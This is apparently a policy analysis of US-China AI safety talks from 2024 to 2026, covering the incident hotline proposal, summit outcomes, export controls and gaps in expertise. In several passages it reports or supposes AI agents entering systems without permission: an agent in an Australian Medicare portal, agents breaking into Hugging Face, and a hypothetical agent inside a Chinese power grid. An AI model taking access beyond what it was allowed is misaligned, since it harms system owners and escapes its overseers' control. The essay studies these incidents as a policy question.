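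The two governments had published little more about the channel by early December. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were creating, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A week later, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* predicted that Trump and Xi would try to bring the channel closer to completion in Shenzhen. In his public account of that meeting, Bessent emphasized military decisions, and neither government announced that the channel had opened.

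| | Public position by early December 2026 | Elmgren and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Not announced | The State Department and the US government's AI testing center; China's foreign ministry and internet regulator |
| Which incidents count | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response |
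| How fast | "Promptly", in Bessent's description, with no deadline | Faster than existing lines, with no fixed time |

The governments may have agreed on more in private, but a laboratory can't prepare to report an incident if it doesn't know which incidents it should report or whom to tell.

Bessent's wording covers a government that warns about its own models. In the power-grid example, Beijing found the intruder first and needed to ask about someone else's model. If governments could use the channel only to report problems with their own models, neither side would have used it until the American laboratory noticed its mistake.

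Elmgren and Koh's definition also might not cover the agent in the grid. The agent caused no damage, so officials could argue over whether it had endangered anyone, yet it would have alarmed Beijing because it looked like preparation for an attack. Their proposal also leaves clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, but the victim may at first believe it is facing one. A better test for using the channel would be whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack, even if it has caused no damage.

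Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports but says China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. (Cai's views also appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.) In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing group to agree on definitions and warning procedures and to review incidents afterwards. They base it on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. The review would give officials a regular reason to meet, as the yearly naval meetings did in the Cold War.

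### When the warning comes too late

Even with a fast hotline, a government can't warn a rival about an AI incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September.

At least 72 days passed between the break-in and the notice. For at least 32 of them, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Another 10 to 40 days passed before Australia received the notice, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery could have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring of the agent could have shortened the first.

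Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If Beijing had found the intruder in a Chinese portal in July, a warning in September would have looked like an excuse.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has a dependable way to learn of AI incidents from its companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September sets no reporting deadline. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies.

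Elmgren and Koh would still set up the channel now, because waiting for complete domestic reporting could take too long. That is reasonable if both sides understand that the absence of a warning is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Until companies have to report incidents, the US government may be silent only because it doesn't know about one.

### Disbelief, deception and cover-ups

A rival may not believe the warning, and timing affects this more than wording does. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a break-in was deliberate. If Washington calls it an accident only after Beijing has found it, the claim is weak evidence, because a guilty government would usually say the same. If nine in ten guilty governments and all innocent ones would make the claim, Beijing's estimate falls only to 68 per cent.

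Suppose Washington reports the break-in before Beijing finds it. Half of innocent governments might do that, but perhaps only one guilty government in 50 would reveal a still-secret operation. Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is guilty would then fall to about 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the Medicare delay would have been so damaging between rivals.

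A government could exploit private warnings by confessing to one break-in to draw attention away from another. It could also attack on purpose and blame a laboratory. Leaders have lied on crisis lines. When President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

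The receiver can protect itself by treating a warning as a lead to investigate. Chinese engineers should keep searching the rest of the grid after the agent stops, and should not tell the laboratory how they found the agent, since that would help the next intruder. One escape could plausibly be an accident, but if the same laboratory loses three agents in a year, Beijing has reason to demand that it stop testing them, whether the cause is malice or carelessness. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about blame out of the channel, which would make it easier to use. But Beijing would most urgently want to know whether Washington caused the incident on purpose, and would need an official who could answer.

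Governments could also use private warnings to hide failures from the public. The laboratory would avoid bad publicity, Washington would avoid calls for regulation, and Beijing would avoid admitting that its grid was easy to enter, but hospitals and other companies would remain exposed to the same agent. The governments could send operators the technical signs of the intrusion within a day or two, without naming the laboratory or the affected country. They could also set a date in their first call for publishing what happened, before either knew how embarrassing the full account would be.

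## The official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The agreement to create an incident channel came out of official talks that began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for two years and resumed under President Trump. American and Chinese officials have always discussed AI in private, so their record cannot be used to compare closed talks with open ones, but it can show which talks led to agreements and how the two governments behaved in public before and after them.

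### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 produced no joint statement and no plan for cooperation. Washington called the meeting "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Each government also published its own complaints. The US had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China had protested against US restrictions on its AI industry.

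The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North American relations, with domestic technology regulators in supporting roles. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society thinks the talks badly lacked technical expertise. Both accounts could be right if the American experts knew AI policy well but did not work for an office that tests models.

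According to a White House official, the Chinese also rejected the American proposal on nuclear weapons in Geneva. Xi accepted it six months later, when he and President Biden affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Private experts had already agreed on this, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. Privacy may have helped, because Beijing had not announced its refusal in May and so could agree in November without appearing to retreat. But Beijing may also have been saving its consent for a leaders' meeting, where it would earn more goodwill.

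The goodwill did not last. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 entities to a trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Neither move violated the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The statement set no date for another meeting on AI, and the Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025.

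### The agreement to resume, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to agree on them with a competitor. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent listed AI among the three most important achievements of the visit and said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors.

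Beijing announced that the two governments had made a commitment, but when Trump was asked about guardrails, he said, "That could be." Little is known about what the leaders said in private, so it is hard to tell whether Trump understated what he had agreed to or Beijing overstated it.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18. In the meantime, Washington created its voluntary process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. Asia Society recounts that it also used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Washington took both measures alone, although they dealt with risks that the two governments had planned to discuss.

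### Two texts from Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier who also leads the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

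By the end of that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders had agreed on a regular dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments published separate texts, which differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese text gives the name as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the timing as "in November 2026", which would have ruled out the October meeting that the American wording allowed.

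The difference over the date would matter only if the governments met early, but the difference over the name is more revealing. Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's text calls it AI. Perhaps Chinese officials agreed to use Trump's term only in English, or only in his presence. Either way, one government's account of what both had agreed did not reliably indicate what the other would publish.

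A Chinese account offers a glimpse of the closed talks. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September, so the governments left specific problems for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The source, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, is a social media account linked to Chinese state television. It listed three areas for further work:

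- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control
- which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not
- how to bring more countries into the discussion

The US government had already shown little interest in bringing in more countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said much the same in Shenzhen two months later.

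### Ten days in November

Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November promised very little. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", expected an exchange of testing methods, and said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. A speech like this avoids promising voters more than a negotiation can deliver, and Bessent could present even a list of good testing practices as the outcome he had predicted.

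On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule, which increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury was therefore preparing for safety talks with Beijing while it drafted restrictions on Chinese AI companies.

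The rule could reflect a deliberate policy of cooperating on safety and competing on everything else. It could also reflect domestic pressure, since it followed a scandal over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips and came just after Trump's party lost the midterm elections. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In public, Xi again called for human control of AI. In a speech against "globalist regulation", Trump also said AI had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

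Trump's public and private positions differ less than they first appear to, because he described the private one publicly himself. On the day of his speech, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations for safety and would work on reasonable ones together, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The next day, he told reporters at the White House that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

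A leader using tough public language to cover for a private concession would be unlikely to reveal it on television within hours. Trump seems to have opposed rules that many countries would write while accepting modest ones that he could settle with Xi. His speech may still have been posturing, but it was probably aimed at global regulation rather than the bilateral talks.

Bessent described the understanding on military AI in an interview with CNBC on 20 November. He gave three versions of it:

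- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The opening version seems to forbid an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun makes a military decision without a person. The last version would allow it, because the gun does not launch a major operation. The last version would also allow a system that chose targets by itself after a general had ordered the attack.

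In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and claimed that any AI-based attack came from them. He said the best defense was for American companies to stay ahead. The closed meeting evidently did not soften his public remarks about China, even as he announced an agreement with it.

### Whether Beijing confirmed the military pledge

The published Chinese accounts do not contain the pledge. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words. Neither mentioned military decisions. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

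Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that day reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported. The declaration would have been an obvious place for a sentence about humans and AI, although Putin would then have had to agree to it too.

Beijing may have left the pledge out for any of several reasons. Xi may have endorsed human control in general terms that Bessent made more specific. He may have accepted the pledge but not wanted to advertise a limit on his own armed forces. Or Chinese officials may have thought the pledge added nothing to their position, since in 2024 their ambassador to the United Nations had called for human control of weapon systems.

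Beijing's silence is only weak evidence against Bessent's account. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Xi agreed to the pledge. Beijing might have a 50 per cent chance of staying silent rather than confirming the pledge if he did agree, and a 60 per cent chance of staying silent rather than contradicting Bessent and embarrassing Trump if he did not. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate only to 66 per cent.

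Beijing's silence about the Shenzhen pledge especially weakens it as a commitment. In 2024 both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons, so either could later quote the other's words. If Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen pledge, it could quote only its own treasury secretary, who had given three versions. None of them included a way for either government to check the other's compliance.

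### From Shenzhen to Miami

The two sides had planned to hold the next exchange of the AI dialogue on 27 November, within the trade consultations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have replaced it, because on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. In September, China's Commerce Ministry had announced the AI talks within days. Its long statement of 1 December, reported in World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*, instead listed complaints against the United States, including the new limits on renting chips abroad and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. The officials may have met without publicity, or one government may have postponed the meeting.

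Relations were getting worse by then. In late November the United States proposed tariffs of up to 20 per cent on 14 economies, including China, which rejected them as unilateralism, according to Últimas Noticias' *China rechaza los nuevos aranceles de EEUU*. On 30 November three US government bodies warned American companies about growing risks in China, and China told the United States to stop its "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

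The Commerce Ministry also said that the American measures departed from the two leaders' consensus. Washington had tried since September to keep chips out of the AI talks, but this complaint shows that Beijing saw the chip rules as part of the same relationship. On 4 December Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain". By then the restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026).

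Beijing had meanwhile proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that could be used for hacking and that companies had trained on sensitive data. Such controls might help keep dangerous models from criminals, which Bessent had named as the purpose of the talks in May. Beijing may also have had other reasons, such as protecting Chinese data or answering the American rules. Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

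### What could explain the progress

The table compares the five occasions on four conditions that might have produced agreement.

| Occasion | Closed talks | Leaders' meeting | Trade truce | Recent alarm about AI | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Yes | No | No | Limited | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Limited | Human control of nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over models that find software flaws | To start a dialogue |
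| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over agents that broke into computer systems | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A military pledge, by the American account |

The two governments held closed talks on every occasion, including the one that produced nothing, so confidentiality cannot explain why some talks succeeded and others did not. It may still have been necessary, but this is unknown because no government tried negotiating in public. An open debate about nuclear command in 2024 would probably have forced Beijing to defend its refusal, and a public offer of chip exports in September 2026 would have been politically disastrous for Trump.

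All four commitments came out of leaders' meetings. A simple explanation is that leaders want something to announce. A summit also gives officials a deadline, and a president can overrule an agency that objects. Personal warmth seems a weaker explanation. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, an honor he had given no other foreign leader (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but he also reached an agreement with Biden, with whom he had a much cooler relationship.

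If this explanation is right, the commitments should also be short and vague, because officials have to finish them by a fixed date. The Chinese negotiators' complaint about lack of time fits this. Another announcement in Miami would be only weak evidence for the explanation, since leaders rarely leave a summit without announcing something.

The trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, gave both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel over AI. The same two officials oversee the truce and the AI dialogue as part of the same consultations. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but a trade dispute could end both the truce and the dialogue. The truce cannot explain the Lima statement, which came before it. If the truce lapses in January and the AI talks continue, that would suggest it mattered less to the 2026 agreements than it now appears.

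Alarm at AI incidents best explains the subjects the governments chose. In spring 2026, new American models found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent warned that criminals could use AI to attack banks. In May he described the coming talks as a way to keep such models from non-state actors. Over the summer, AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and in September the talks produced an incident channel.

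In September, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Alarm about AI could still have shaped the agreements through Bessent, who ran the talks and was responsible for protecting banks.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, offered a different reason. He said Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, The Straits Times reported. Trump stressed that lead almost every time he discussed the talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones could make Trump less willing to negotiate, even though Washington would then have more to fear from accidents with Chinese AI.

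### Buying time and trading chips

Some critics suspect that Beijing uses talks to delay new US restrictions while Chinese companies catch up, since Washington might hold back to keep the dialogue going. In November, however, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before a leaders' meeting and 11 days before the planned AI exchange, which is evidence against this suspicion. Washington may have held back other measures without the public knowing, so the talks could still have helped Beijing.

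Talks can also help a government deflect criticism at home. VOA quoted a Democratic member of Congress who wanted lawmakers to pause the development of advanced AI. Trump could answer such demands by pointing to his talks with Xi instead of accepting a law. Nothing in the record shows that he intended this, but he did benefit from sounding open to "moderate" rules, even though none had been written.

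Singer objects mainly to a trade of chips for safety, in which Washington would relax its export controls and Beijing would promise to make its AI safer. Washington rejected such a trade in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again. The trade would be unequal because a Chinese company could use delivered chips for years, whatever Beijing did next, while Washington would have a promise that it could not yet verify.

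Rented chips would be less risky to trade than delivered ones, because a data center can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The customer would keep any models it had already trained but could not train more there. The November rule removed this option by restricting rentals. Washington could lift the restrictions in exchange for a specific promise on safety, but American critics would object that this helped a rival's AI industry.

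Chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States would license for sale to China. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next main model on its own chips. But Beijing objected when Washington cut off access to better chips abroad, so it still wanted them.

Singer still favors talks between the governments. He thinks the chance of useful talks has improved since 2024 because Chinese researchers take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has tested models for such risks, and a founder of Anthropic said its results resembled his company's. Singer would have the two sides compare how they organize tests but withhold the methods they use to extract dangerous information from a model.

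McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is not far enough behind the United States in AI to give up on catching up. Even so, he sees some value in helping each government understand the risks.

### What Chinese experts want

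Chinese experts have also asked for a narrow agenda, but for different reasons. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three principles: information exchange should be reciprocal, the agenda should be limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and nuclear command, and developing countries should have a say in global AI governance. These are her own views, not Beijing's policy.

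Reciprocity would mean that if Chinese laboratories explained how they tested models, American ones would do the same. The two governments could easily promise this, but would find it hard to measure. An equal exchange of test results might reveal more about the United States, because American companies run many of the world's most advanced models. An equal number of visits might reveal more about China, which keeps more of its system secret.

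Cai wants a limited agenda so that Washington cannot use safety as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, including open-source models and cloud services. The November rule restricted access to cloud services on national security grounds, which is close to what she feared. An American official could reply that the Chinese military might also use the chips that cloud services rent out. Singer and Cai could therefore agree that talks should cover only a few extreme risks but disagree about whether to leave out chips.

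Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed rules about risk, since he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. The pledge that Bessent described did neither, and although it covered many more military decisions than the Lima statement, it gave less detail about what a human had to do.

### Officials without the expertise, experts without the authority

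Secrecy may matter less to these talks than whether anyone can carry out what the leaders agree to. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the officials with the power to make decisions. When leaders endorse a dialogue under those conditions, they get a channel for talking but no lasting process for solving problems.

On the American side, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but it cannot block a release and depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has the president's confidence but has few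 staff working on AI. China has a similar problem, with responsibility divided among several ministries and the armed forces.

This argument explains problems that secrecy cannot. The Geneva talks were private, but they still lapsed when the officials who ran them left office. In September 2026 the governments could agree to report incidents but had not settled what counted as one. Defining an incident requires people who understand both the technology and what their own government will accept, and neither side seems to have brought enough of them.

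Weak bureaucracies can produce vague agreements, but governments also leave terms undefined because they disagree or want to keep their freedom to act. Washington had plenty of experts who could have written down one version of the Shenzhen pledge, but nobody published one.

Talks on the use of AI to build nuclear weapons would help to separate these explanations, because officials already have expertise in that subject. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. China's safety framework also lists nuclear misuse as a danger. If the two governments could agree on detailed rules for nuclear misuse but not for cyberattacks, a lack of expertise would be a plausible reason, but so would their greater suspicion of each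 other over hacking. If they could not agree even on nuclear misuse, where both want to keep weapons from terrorists, better staffing would probably not be enough to produce an agreement.
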